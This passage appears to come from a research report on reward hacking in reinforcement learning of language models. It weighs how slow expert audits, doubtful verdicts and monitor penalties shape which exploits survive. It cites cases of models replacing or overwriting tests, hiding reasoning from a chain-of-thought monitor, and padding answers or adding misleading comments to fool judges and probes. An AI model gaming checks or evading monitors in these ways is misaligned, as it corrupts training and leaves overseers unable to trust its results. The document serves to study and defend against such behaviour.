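However, the result depends on how much longer subtle exploits last, and not simply on how slow the audits are.

| Situation | Plain exploits last | Subtle exploits last | Average number in use | Subtle share |
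|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 steps | 18 steps | 2.0 | 90% |
| Every verdict takes ten times as long | 20 steps | 180 steps | 20 | 90% |
| Every verdict waits an extra 100 steps | 102 steps | 118 steps | 22 | 54% |
| The policy finds plain exploits nine times as often | 2 steps | 18 steps | 3.6 | 50% |

A long queue that delays every verdict equally leaves many more exploits in use but makes the mix of plain and subtle ones more even. Most of the 366-step delay in the earlier example was waiting time. If plain exploits skipped the day of second opinions, their verdicts would take 318 steps, and subtle exploits would make up only about 54% of those in use. The subtle share also falls if exploits disappear without a verdict. In the exp(−L/D) model, a mean natural lifetime of 8 steps lowers it from 90% to 80%.

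In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, in which a monitor detects one exploit immediately and never detects the others. They trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code arithmetic puzzles, where the model could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check on how often it uses each number, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor flagged every replaced test and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in 2.0% of attempts and removed the check in 1.6%.

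Without a penalty, the model came to replace the test in most attempts. A penalty on flagged attempts eliminated that exploit, but the model then removed the check in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer who relied on this monitor might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

The exploit that took over, removing the check, had been available from the start and did not have to become less visible. In another condition, the monitor controlled which parameters each attempt could update but did not change the reward. Replacing the tests remained common during training, and the undetected exploits did not spread. This suggests that removing the check became common because the penalty had eliminated test replacement, a more successful exploit. The experiment did not vary the delay, so it supports the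 general argument about which exploits survive but does not measure the effect of slow audits.

### When "cannot tell" counts as a pass

Some trajectories leave an expert unsure no matter how long they study them. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 trajectories in which three frontier models, prompted to look for ways around the tests, cheated on command-line tasks. In 849 of them, the model used a loophole that satisfied the letter of the task but violated its intent, and two careful experts could easily disagree about such a case.

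A team has to decide what reward to give a doubtful attempt. Suppose experts judge attempts that have passed the tests, with the invented results below. An attempt earns 0 if the experts call it a cheat and 1 if they call it legitimate.

| | Plain exploit | Subtle exploit | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it a cheat | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Experts cannot tell | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Experts call it legitimate | 5% | 10% | 75% |
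| Average reward if "cannot tell" earns 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average reward if "cannot tell" earns 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Average reward if "cannot tell" earns 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Among attempts that pass the tests, honest work earns the most under all three rules. But if exploits always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, honest work earns an average of 0.475 under the most lenient rule. The subtle exploit earns 0.70, so training favours it. Under the strictest rule, honest work averages 0.375 and the subtle exploit only 0.10.

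The strict rule withholds reward from a fifth of the honest work that passes. That could discourage unusual but legitimate solutions, which are often the hardest to judge. A team could instead leave doubtful attempts out of the update, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages them. Of the remaining attempts, 94% of the honest work and 25% of the subtle exploits would earn the reward.

A similar choice arises when an automatic check fails. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "fail-closed" scoring, which gives an agent no credit for crashing or disrupting the grader. Xiaomi's fallback in the MiMo-V2.6 run instead kept the original reward.

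Payment can also lead unsure evaluators to give confident verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid computing students to judge programs. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while an "unsure" answer earned $2, so a student with no idea could expect $5 from a confident guess. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, counted them as rejections, and warned against reading the ratings as true probabilities. A team that pays experts per settled case could create the same incentive without noticing.

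Experts' doubt would be a problem even if they delivered every verdict within one training step. Delay makes the problem worse because a trajectory they have not read usually keeps its automatic reward, just as, under the lenient rule, one they are unsure about does.

### How penalties can teach concealment

A penalty applies only to cheating that a checker detects. If an exploit looks different across attempts, the versions the checker misses keep their reward, and training reinforces them even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

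The best-known evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment, published by Baker and colleagues in 2025, in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning. Rogero reports that they found a model can learn to obscure its reasoning and keep cheating when developers build such a monitor into the training signal. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the monitor's penalty reduced the cheating itself only slightly. A team that judged success by the monitor's alarms would still have seen a large improvement.

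In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied which monitors are most vulnerable. They reused Qwen3-4B and the exploitable programming problems from their earlier work, and ran each version of the training ten times. Some runs used a language model as the judge, and others used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With a simple penalty from either monitor, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

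The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as, or better than, realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. With the 90% accurate version, honest attempts still earned more on average than cheats (about 1.25 versus 0.8). Random mistakes do not reward any particular style of cheating, but if a monitor's misses follow a pattern, attempts that fit the pattern keep their reward. Expert audits probably have patterned misses too, because experts overlook subtle exploits more often than plain ones.

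In the runs with a probe, the policy first adopted cheating that the probe already missed. It changed in ways that made the probe less accurate only after cheating had become dominant. Selection among existing behaviours therefore came before learned concealment, and a check only at the end of training would not have revealed this order.

When penalties were light or infrequent, the policy learned to cheat despite them, without first learning to avoid detection. An expert audit of a few dozen trajectories is a similarly weak signal, so it may not teach much concealment. The risk of concealment probably grows if the team turns the experts' verdicts into an automatic monitor and penalises every attempt it flags.

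#### Whether people become easier to mislead

It is less clear that training makes a model's work harder for people to judge. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a reward that imitates human approval. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests.

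| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of these settings, so the models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

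A later re-examination casts serious doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded, and the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly.

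The three then repeated the training with the general reward and the full stories, but they also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking was still absent. The original result was therefore fragile, although the missing text alone does not explain it. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

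*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence for that incentive. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements. Neither this study nor the one by Wen and colleagues tested penalties from expert audits, so neither shows how a policy would respond to them.

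### Many exploits remain in plain view

Models often explain their exploits openly in their reasoning, which suggests that concealment is not the usual result of reinforcement learning. Thaman tested 13 finished models on tasks, such as cleaning data and analysing logs, that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts in the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them in 13.9% of runs. Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale.

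These rationales usually presented the shortcut as sensible problem-solving. One agent, for example, submitted invented results and an empty model file, and explained that it was prioritising a valid submission because time was limited. An expert who read this reasoning could easily have identified the exploit. In the other 28% of episodes, the expert would have had to find the evidence in the agent's actions.

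The benchmark used fixed rules to flag exploits, so it could also have missed some. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found none, but at the 95% confidence level the true rate among such runs could still be almost 6%. The average exploit rate across the benchmark was 6.5%, so missed cases could nearly double it. Thaman therefore treats the published rates as lower bounds.

Models trained on exploitable tasks do not always search thoroughly for subtle exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov found that their trained models sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts in new environments, or tried one exploit and then stopped. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. A policy that rarely looks beyond the first exploit that works may find subtle ones too seldom for their longer survival under slow audits to matter much.

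A model's failure to mention an exploit in its reasoning does not prove that it learned to conceal it. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw their other model, Kimi K2.5, announce that it was going to cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the reasoning often left out the exploit even though the researchers had not trained for concealment. A common training rule that keeps a policy close to its original version may also contribute to these omissions, since the UK's AI Security Institute has linked it to unfaithful reasoning.

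An auditor's work is much easier when the model reasons openly. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score their collection of hacks, using a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of legitimate trajectories. It detected 82% of hacks when it could read the original reasoning, 62% when the researchers had removed explicit mentions of hacking from it, and 44% when it saw only commands and their output. Removing the explicit mentions reduced detection most for exploits that closely resemble legitimate work.

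### Testing the survival effect with planted exploits

A team cannot use its own audit records to confirm the 90% predicted in the survival example. Suppose subtle exploits make up 90% of those in use, but experts recognise only 5% of them, compared with 95% of the plain ones. Out of every 100 exploits they examine, experts would record 4.5 subtle ones and 9.5 plain ones, so about two-thirds of the recorded exploits would be plain. A low confirmed rate, such as MiMo's share below 2%, is ambiguous for the same reason.

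Checking the results with a different automatic monitor may not help enough. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues trained against a judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

Researchers could avoid this problem by planting exploits and logging every use with software that the agent cannot reach. The log would correctly identify even the planted exploits that human auditors find hard to detect. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes a related experiment: penalising only the easily detected hacks and observing what happens to the rest. Ward and colleagues came close to running this experiment, but a test of slow audits would also have to vary the audit delay.

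The planted exploits should come in matched pairs, one plain and one subtle. Both should pass the tests at the same rate, and the untrained model should use them at the same low rate. Before training, experts would judge examples without knowing which contained exploits. Their reading times and error rates would show how hard each exploit is to audit. The *Terminal Wrench* collection could supply candidate exploits.

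During training, the log would act as an auditor that never makes a mistake, and software would close each exploit a fixed number of steps after its first use. There would be no doubtful verdicts and nothing to gain from concealment, so only the delay would differ between conditions. If the policy discovers both kinds equally often, the survival argument makes these predictions:

| Condition | Delay for plain exploits | Delay for subtle exploits | Predicted subtle share |
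|---|---|---|---|
| Equal delays | 10 steps | 10 steps | 50% |
| Longer delay for subtle exploits | 2 steps | 18 steps | 90% |
| Longer delay for plain exploits | 18 steps | 2 steps | 10% |

The condition with the longer delay for plain exploits would be the most informative, because if subtle exploits still dominated there, something other than delay would have to explain their dominance. A control without audits would show how often the policy finds each kind of exploit and how long each lasts when nobody intervenes.

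If one exploit of each kind is discovered every ten steps, a 400-step run would need about 40 of each. Ten runs for each of the four conditions would take about 240 hours at 54 seconds per step, the speed of the earlier Qwen3-4B experiments. Tasks should be equally difficult throughout, because difficulty itself affects cheating. In Wong and colleagues' experiments without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set.

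The main outcome would be the share of attempts that use each kind of exploit. For longer delays, researchers could also record the onset of reward hacking, which *SimHack* (2026) defines as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. They would also need tests that the policy never sees, to detect any exploits it finds that nobody planted.

Further runs could add the other effects one at a time. To study doubt, the researchers could replace some correct verdicts with "cannot tell" and vary the reward for those attempts. To study concealment, they could let a real monitor decide the penalties and use the log only for measurement. They would then have to compare detection rates for each exploit separately, because the overall rate can fall for two different reasons. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of plain exploits and 40% of subtle ones, and 80% of exploits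 are plain, so overall detection is 80%. If the mix shifts to 80% subtle, overall detection falls to 50%, although neither kind has become harder to detect. It also falls to 50% if the mix stays the same but the policy learns to make plain exploits less visible, so that the monitor detects only about 53% of them.

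## Spotting migration in a live run and choosing what experts read

Researchers who plant exploits can log every use of them, but in an ordinary training run the team must infer migration from its own records. The most useful records are the share of attempts that use each known exploit, the share of passing attempts that experts reject, and the time it takes to identify a new exploit. These records also help the team decide which trajectories its experts should read next.

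### A table of exploit families

The team can keep a table with a row for each exploit family and a column for each group of training steps. The rows can follow the classification in *Aligning Autoresearch*, which describes what the agent does in each category, gives an example, and separates hacks that work on many tasks from hacks that depend on how one task measures success. A task-specific exploit may disappear from the table only because the run has moved on to other tasks, so its row should show how many attempts the policy made at the exploit's task.

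The figures below are invented and follow the strict form of migration described in the earlier timeline. The team draws samples at steps 150 and 210, and experts deliver each set of verdicts sixty steps later. Exploits always pass the tests, and honest attempts pass 35% of the time.

| Share of all attempts | Step 120 | Step 150 | Step 180 | Step 210 | Step 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A, early exit (first label at step 210) | 10% | 35% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
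| Exploit B, rewritten test report (first label at step 270) | 0% | 0.5% | 25% | 43% | 45% |
| Passes with no known exploit | 32% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Passes with no known exploit, before experts labelled B | 32% | 23% | 45% | 63% | 64% |

The team can fill in the row for B only after step 270, by searching stored trajectories. At step 210 it would have the row for A and the last row, which show that A has nearly gone and that passes without a known exploit have risen from 23% to 63% in sixty steps. This looks like success, but honest skill rarely grows that fast, so experts should read some of those unexplained passes next.

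How broadly each row is defined also matters. For the rebound in *From Rebound to Remedy*, a single row for "rewrites the tests" would fall after about step 10 and rise again from about step 25, while separate rows would show that a different kind of rewrite accounted for the rise. Recording each family's pass rate would also show that the early rewrites declined because they earned no reward, not because anyone had fixed the problem.

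The table also gives the time from an exploit's first appearance to its first label. "First appearance" needs a threshold, such as 1% of attempts, because a model may rarely use an exploit even before training begins. If B crossed 1% at step 155, its first label came 115 steps later. The first 55 of those steps passed before the next draw, and the audit took the other 60. In this case, drawing samples more often could save almost as much time as eliminating the audit delay.

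### Checking a verdict when it arrives

When experts deliver a verdict on an exploit, the team should find out how often the current policy still uses it:

1. Write a search for the exploit's mechanism, such as any command that ends the program before the tests finish, and check it against the trajectories that experts labelled.
2. Run the search on the batches that supplied the experts' sample and on the most recent batches.
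3. Divide the current share of attempts by the earlier share.
4. Apply the verdict, and draw a fresh random sample for the next audit.

The team should measure the share before it applies the verdict, because an effective penalty also lowers the share. In the example, A's share fell from 35% to 1%, a ratio of about 0.03. A ratio that low, with the share still falling, means penalties on new attempts would be stale. If the ratio is near or above 1, the verdict still applies.

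The same measure can describe a whole audit round. Suppose experts reject 16 attempts, and 14 of those attempts use exploits whose current share is less than a tenth of what it was. Then 88% of the round's cheating verdicts are stale. The one-tenth cut-off is arbitrary, but the team should keep it constant so that it can compare rounds.

If an exploit leaves a clear trace, a search can cover all 25,000 trajectories in a large batch. For a subtle exploit, experts may have to read a fresh sample. With a sample of 40, they could miss an exploit present in up to about 7% of trajectories, and the policy may have changed again by the time they finish. The stale-verdict measure is therefore least reliable for the exploits that are hardest to audit.

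A stale verdict does not by itself prove that the policy has switched to another exploit. The policy may have moved to honest work, as happened when models learned to write valid certificates instead of bluffing. To distinguish the two, the team needs the gap between the automatic reward and the experts' judgement. If p is the share of attempts that pass and q is the share of randomly chosen passes that experts reject, then:

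gap = p × q

If 64% of attempts pass and experts reject 28 of 40 random passes, the gap is 0.64 × 0.70, or about 45 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 points. Forty audits are enough to show that cheating accounts for most of the reward, but too few to find a rare exploit.

A stricter automatic check can give a faster but narrower version of this gap. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* rewarded models through an evaluator known to be exploitable, kept a strict one for auditing only, and reported pass rates from both. Because the strict evaluator never affects the reward, training gives the policy no direct incentive to defeat it. The gap still misses any exploit that passes both evaluators, so random expert audits remain necessary.

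### Telling a fix from a switch

The next table compares three invented runs. In all three, the amount of exploit A is the same at step 150, and the verdict on A takes effect at step 210.

| Share of all attempts | Real fix | Strict form | Weaker form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at step 150 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| A at step 210, just before the verdict takes effect | 42% | 1% | 42% |
| A at step 240 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
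| B at step 240 | 1% | 45% | 41% |
| Attempts that pass the tests, step 210 → 240 | 63% → 36% | 64% → 64% | 63% → 62% |
| Passes that experts accept, step 240 | 34% | 19% | 20% |
| Gap at step 240 | 2 points | 45 points | 42 points |

A team that looked only at A's share at step 240 could not tell these runs apart. A's share at step 210 identifies the strict form but does not distinguish the real fix from the weaker form.

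The pass rate is an early clue to which of those two is happening. If A supplied two-thirds of all passes and the penalty removes it, the pass rate should drop sharply, as it does in the real fix. In the weaker form, the pass rate is almost unchanged at step 240 because B has replaced A. If the pass rate holds steady after a major exploit disappears, the team should read more passing attempts, since only an audit can show whether the passes now come from honest work or another exploit.

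Experts would not finish judging a sample from step 240 until step 300. The gap is the best of the three kinds of evidence but also the slowest to arrive, so the team may have to act on the pass rate and the exploit table first.

### Finding when a shortcut began

Once experts have named an exploit, the team can look back through the run to find when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can find that point from training logs. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each response against written criteria. The researchers gave this judge a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for responses that praise themselves. The bias could raise a response's score by up to 0.5 points over the unbiased judge's score.

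They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bias in six. To estimate when exploitation began, they tracked the average difference between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the shortcut. They took the first step at which both signals crossed their thresholds, repeated this for twelve pairs of thresholds, and used the most common result as the reference. The reference steps ranged from 68 to 478. One shortcut grew so gradually that its possible start ranged from step 301 to step 443, so a single "first step" can be misleadingly precise.

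The agent saw the prompts, responses, training steps, criteria and overall scores, but not the unbiased scores or the nature of the bias. Wang and colleagues describe four individual searches in detail:

| Training run | Shortcut | Agent's date | Reference date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Words related to "empower" | 115 | 116 |
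| Instruction following | Self-praise | 480 | 478 |
| Instruction following (boundary case) | Words related to "empower" | 631 | 116 |

In the three successful searches, the agent used a method called "bracket-and-shrink". It sampled checkpoints across the whole run, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and measured how common the suspected pattern was at several steps. This gave it a bracket, with the shortcut rare at one end and common at the other. It then read more densely inside the bracket until it could justify a date.

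In the boundary case, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised the cheating in the last one but reported that it started there, which was 515 steps too late. Wang and colleagues warn that this habit confuses when a shortcut is obvious with when it emerged. The two searches for "empower" used different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the search method. In a separate, cleaner test, the researchers limited how many tool calls a single model could make. The model often dated the shortcut near the end of the run, and in several settings its answers improved once it could inspect more checkpoints.

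Comparing only the two ends is even riskier when exploits migrate. In the invented strict run, a checkpoint from before step 100 and another from step 240 would contain almost no early exits, so comparing them would miss exploit A. In the rebound experiments, test rewriting was common at both ends and rare in between, so the same comparison would miss the drop. The initial sweep needs several checkpoints because searching by repeatedly halving an interval works only if the exploit rises once within it.

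Across the six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference date by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which judged a fixed set of checkpoints one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the runs. However, the agent worked on finished runs, each with one planted bias that left visible traces in the text. A live run has no later checkpoints to compare with, and a coding exploit may look like ordinary work. The method is therefore better suited to tracing a suspected exploit than to finding an unsuspected one.

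### Reading the newest trajectories first

If trajectories wait in a queue, experts can start with the oldest or the newest. Network engineers have studied a similar choice using "age of information", the time since the newest update received was produced. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the results for sensors and communication networks.

Let ρ be the load, or the rate at which updates arrive divided by the rate at which the system can process them. At a load of 0.9, nine updates arrive in the time it takes to process ten. For random arrivals and highly variable processing times, the mean age, measured in average processing times, is:

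oldest first: 1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)

newest first, with interruption: 1 + 1/ρ

"With interruption" means the system drops the update it is processing when a newer one arrives. In another version, the system finishes its current update, then takes the newest one waiting and discards the rest. The table gives the results of the survey's formulas for all three rules.

| Load | Oldest first | Newest first, no interruption | Newest first, with interruption |
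|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

If experts need two hours per trajectory and a training step takes half an hour, then at 90% load the freshest verdict would be about 41 steps old on average with oldest-first reading, and about 10 with newest-first reading and no interruption. Oldest-first reading gives the freshest verdicts at about 53% load, so a team using this order would get fresher information by sampling far fewer trajectories, even though its experts would be idle almost half the time.

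The survey does not cover human reviewers, so applying these formulas to audits is an inference. A new sensor reading usually makes the previous one obsolete, but a new trajectory may contain no exploit while an older one contains an exploit that is still in use. The team should therefore store the trajectories it skips, so it can search them later to find when an exploit began.

Interruption is a poor fit for expert reading. Dropping a half-read transcript wastes work, and the expert may have been about to find the decisive command. The formula ignores the wasted work because it assumes that an expert halfway through a transcript needs, on average, as long to finish as one who has just started. Yates and colleagues caution that interruption does not always help. With fixed processing times and a load of 90%, the mean age is 5.8 for oldest-first and 2.7 for newest-first with interruption.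 But if updates arrive twice as fast as the system can process them, newest-first with interruption finishes only about 14% of them. Interruption would also bias an audit towards short transcripts, because experts would more often have to abandon long ones.

At high load, most of the benefit comes from choosing the newest trajectory as the next one to read, so experts can finish the one they have already started. In the earlier example, the team drew 40 trajectories at random from the previous 240 steps, and its experts read ten a day. If they read the newest first, the first day's verdicts would cover roughly the last 60 steps before the draw, rather than behaviour from at least 180 steps before it if they read the oldest first. The order would make no difference if all 40 came from the same step.

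### Random samples, flagged cases and unfamiliar clusters

Experts can read trajectories that the team picks at random, trajectories that a monitor has flagged, or examples from groups of behaviour that look unfamiliar. Random sampling doesn't require the team to guess how the policy might cheat, but it finds rare exploits slowly. If an exploit appears in a share s of trajectories, the chance that n random audits include it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For an exploit in 1% of trajectories, 300 audits give a 95% chance of including it.

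At two hours each, those audits would take 600 expert hours, or 30 working days for the four experts in the example. The exploit's share could change greatly in that time. The 300 audits would also be enough only if experts always recognised the exploit. If they recognised it in only 30% of the cases where it appeared, they would need about 1,000 audits for the same chance of finding it.

#### What a monitor leaves out

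Reading flagged cases is a better use of expert time when the monitor can detect the exploit, but during migration these cases are a misleading sample of the cheating. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of A and 5% of B. In the invented strict run, its correct alarms would fall from about 32% of attempts at step 150 to 3% at step 210, while the share of attempts that cheat rose from 35.5% to 44%. Experts who read only flagged cases would see little of B.

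The model in training also affects what a monitor misses. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' commentary from their collection of hacks, the hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro were the hardest for the monitor to detect and those by GPT-5.4 were the easiest. A team therefore cannot assume that a detection rate measured on one model applies to another, or even to a later version of the same policy.

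#### Finding behaviour that nobody has described

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) offers a way to find exploits that no rule describes. It splits trajectories into individual actions, uses a language model to summarise each one without task-specific details, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then compares two or more groups of trajectories and highlights regions where one group has more actions than the others. A person reads examples from those regions to decide whether the behaviour is a problem.

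The researchers measured how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating:

| Collection | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest model | 3 | 29 |

This is a 6- to 23-fold reduction. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite missing code, the tool led the researchers to a previously unreported leak that let agents recover the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

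An ordinary model judge could have missed this sort of exploit. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that retrieved a fix from a project's history, Claude called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit.

In a live run, the natural groups to compare are recent and earlier batches from the same policy. The researchers compared different models and task conditions rather than training steps, so this use extends their work. At step 210 in the invented run, rewritten test reports should stand out against the batch from step 150. Both batches should contain the same tasks, or the map may highlight a change in the task mix. The method can miss an exploit that is very rare or equally common in both batches, and many unusual clusters will turn out to be legitimate work.

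*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) limits the reading by dividing attempts into two clusters and giving a judge the 16 most representative examples from each to label as hacks, honest attempts or unclear cases. The paper used a language model in place of an expert judge. Reading 16 typical examples can be a quick way to characterise a large cluster, but it is a poor way to find a small exploit at the cluster's edge. The method also cannot separate A from B if both fall in the same cluster.

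#### Which tasks deserve more attention

The team can also direct experts to tasks whose tests are easy to fool. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At least one incorrect patch passed the tests on 14 tasks, nine in the first round and another five in two further rounds that used the failures from the first. A task whose tests reject every incorrect patch in one round could therefore still be vulnerable.

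After adjusting for human difficulty ratings, Rajan found that pass rates among 134 model submissions were about 14 percentage points higher on the vulnerable tasks than on the others. Some of those extra passes may be incorrect solutions, which would make them good candidates for experts to read. But the vulnerable tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings missed. Having many submissions does little to rule that out, because all the models faced the same 49 tasks.

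#### Why some audits must remain random

Tax authorities face a similar choice. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US Internal Revenue Service audits some taxpayers because they look risky and others through a stratified random sample. Auditing the risky cases recovers more unpaid tax, while the random sample shows how much tax goes unpaid overall. The paper combines the two aims by weighting each audited case by the inverse of its selection probability (Horvitz–Thompson estimation).

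Suppose 10,000 attempts pass the tests, and a monitor flags 1,000 of them. Experts read 20 flagged and 20 unflagged attempts, each group chosen at random, and make the following findings:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Passing attempts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Attempts read | 20 | 20 |
| Cheats found | 15 | 2 |
| Weight per cheat | 50 | 450 |
| Estimated cheats | 750 | 900 |

The estimated total is 1,650 cheats, or 16.5% of passes. A team that ignored the weights would count 17 cheats in 40 readings and report 42.5%. Based on the weighted figures, more than half of the cheats are probably among the attempts the monitor did not flag, although experts found only two there. The estimate is imprecise, since finding one fewer cheat in the unflagged group would have lowered it to 1,200. But if the experts had read no unflagged attempts, the team would have had no estimate for that group.

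None of these sources establishes the best mix of readings for auditing a training run. A team with 40 readings per round might start with 20 random trajectories, ten flagged cases and ten examples from unfamiliar clusters. Twenty random readings have a 95% chance of including an exploit only if at least about 14% of trajectories use it, so the team would have to rely mostly on the clusters for early warning of rarer exploits. If most verdicts on flagged cases are stale, the team could move some of those readings to the clusters or the random sample.

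Planned changes in training are another reason for experts to read more. In *SimHack*'s experiments, cheating often took hold earlier when the policy made more attempts at each problem, which gave it more chances to discover a rare exploit. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also led to earlier cheating than many other task orders did, possibly because correct solutions became too rare to compete with the exploits. A team about to make either change could draw a fresh sample just before it and another soon after, without waiting for the next scheduled round.

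## What to do with a verdict that arrives late

A team that learns about an exploit late can change the rewards for future attempts, but this doesn't undo past training. It can also slow or stop the run, or return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which undoes everything learned since that copy was saved. Penalising stored attempts that used the exploit is rarely worthwhile once the policy has stopped using it.

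### Correcting rewards before the next update

The team can learn what to look for in new attempts even from a late verdict. If a checker detects the exploit before each update, as Xiaomi's grader did in the MiMo-V2.6 run, training stops reinforcing it from then on. The team can remove the reward from flagged attempts (a penalty) or leave those attempts out of the update (screening).

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems and tested it on another 113. They named the test function, run_tests(), in the prompt but did not tell the model that it could overwrite the function. A passing solution earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5. Without a countermeasure, the trained models cheated in about 79% of their test answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem but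 still overwrote the function.

The researchers ran each version with three random seeds. Some monitors used the true labels, either unchanged or with deliberate errors added. The other monitors were a probe and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
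| True labels with added errors | 90% | 15% hacking on average; one run learned to hack | Less protection than the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% with the penalty | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | Some protection | Two runs learned to hack |

The researchers also tested true labels degraded to 70% accuracy. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Hacking rose gradually even with perfect screening, possibly because screening kept attempts that solved the problem but also replaced the test function, so training could continue to reinforce the replacement.

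At the same monitor accuracy, penalised models scored about 2.3 percentage points lower on coding than screened ones. A penalty applies to the whole answer, so a false alarm also discourages the honest code in it. Less accurate monitors reduced coding performance with either method, and the judge reduced it most. With true labels, however, both methods produced better coders than training without the loophole did, which surprised the researchers.

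The penalty run that failed had a monitor with 90% accuracy. A hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5 points, and one that it missed earned 3.5. The average was 0.8, so hacking still paid better than an honest failure, which earned 0.5. If a monitor catches a share c of hacks and deducts P points each time, then:

average reward for a hack = 3.5 − c × P

Hacking earns less reward than an honest failure only if the penalty P is greater than 3/c, where c is the fraction of hacks the monitor catches. The threshold is about 3.3 points when the monitor catches 90% of hacks and 5 points when it catches 60%. Wong and colleagues suggested a deduction of 4, although this would make false alarms more harmful. A larger penalty can help here because it arrives while the policy is still using the exploit. But if the policy moves to an exploit that the monitor never catches, c is zero and no penalty is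 large enough.

The models may also have learned to exploit the monitors' weaknesses. In runs where hacking took hold, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one run with the judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge's accuracy on the longest answers fell far below 50%. In a run with the probe, the model may have avoided detection by adding more code comments, some of them misleading. Wong and colleagues saw each pattern in only one or two runs and treat the findings as preliminary.

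Three seeds are too few to judge a method whose runs tend to end with either almost no hacking or a lot. Simple penalties mostly failed in the researchers' later ten-run tests.

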